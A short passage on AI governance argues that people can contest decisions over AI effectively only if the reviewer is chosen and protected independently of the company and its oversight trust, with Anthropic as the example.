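Someone still has to choose the reviewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating power over AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions. People can't contest a board's decision very effectively if the board chooses the reviewer. At Anthropic, for instance, the reviewer would have to come from outside both the company and the trust, and neither should be able to dismiss the reviewer during a case.
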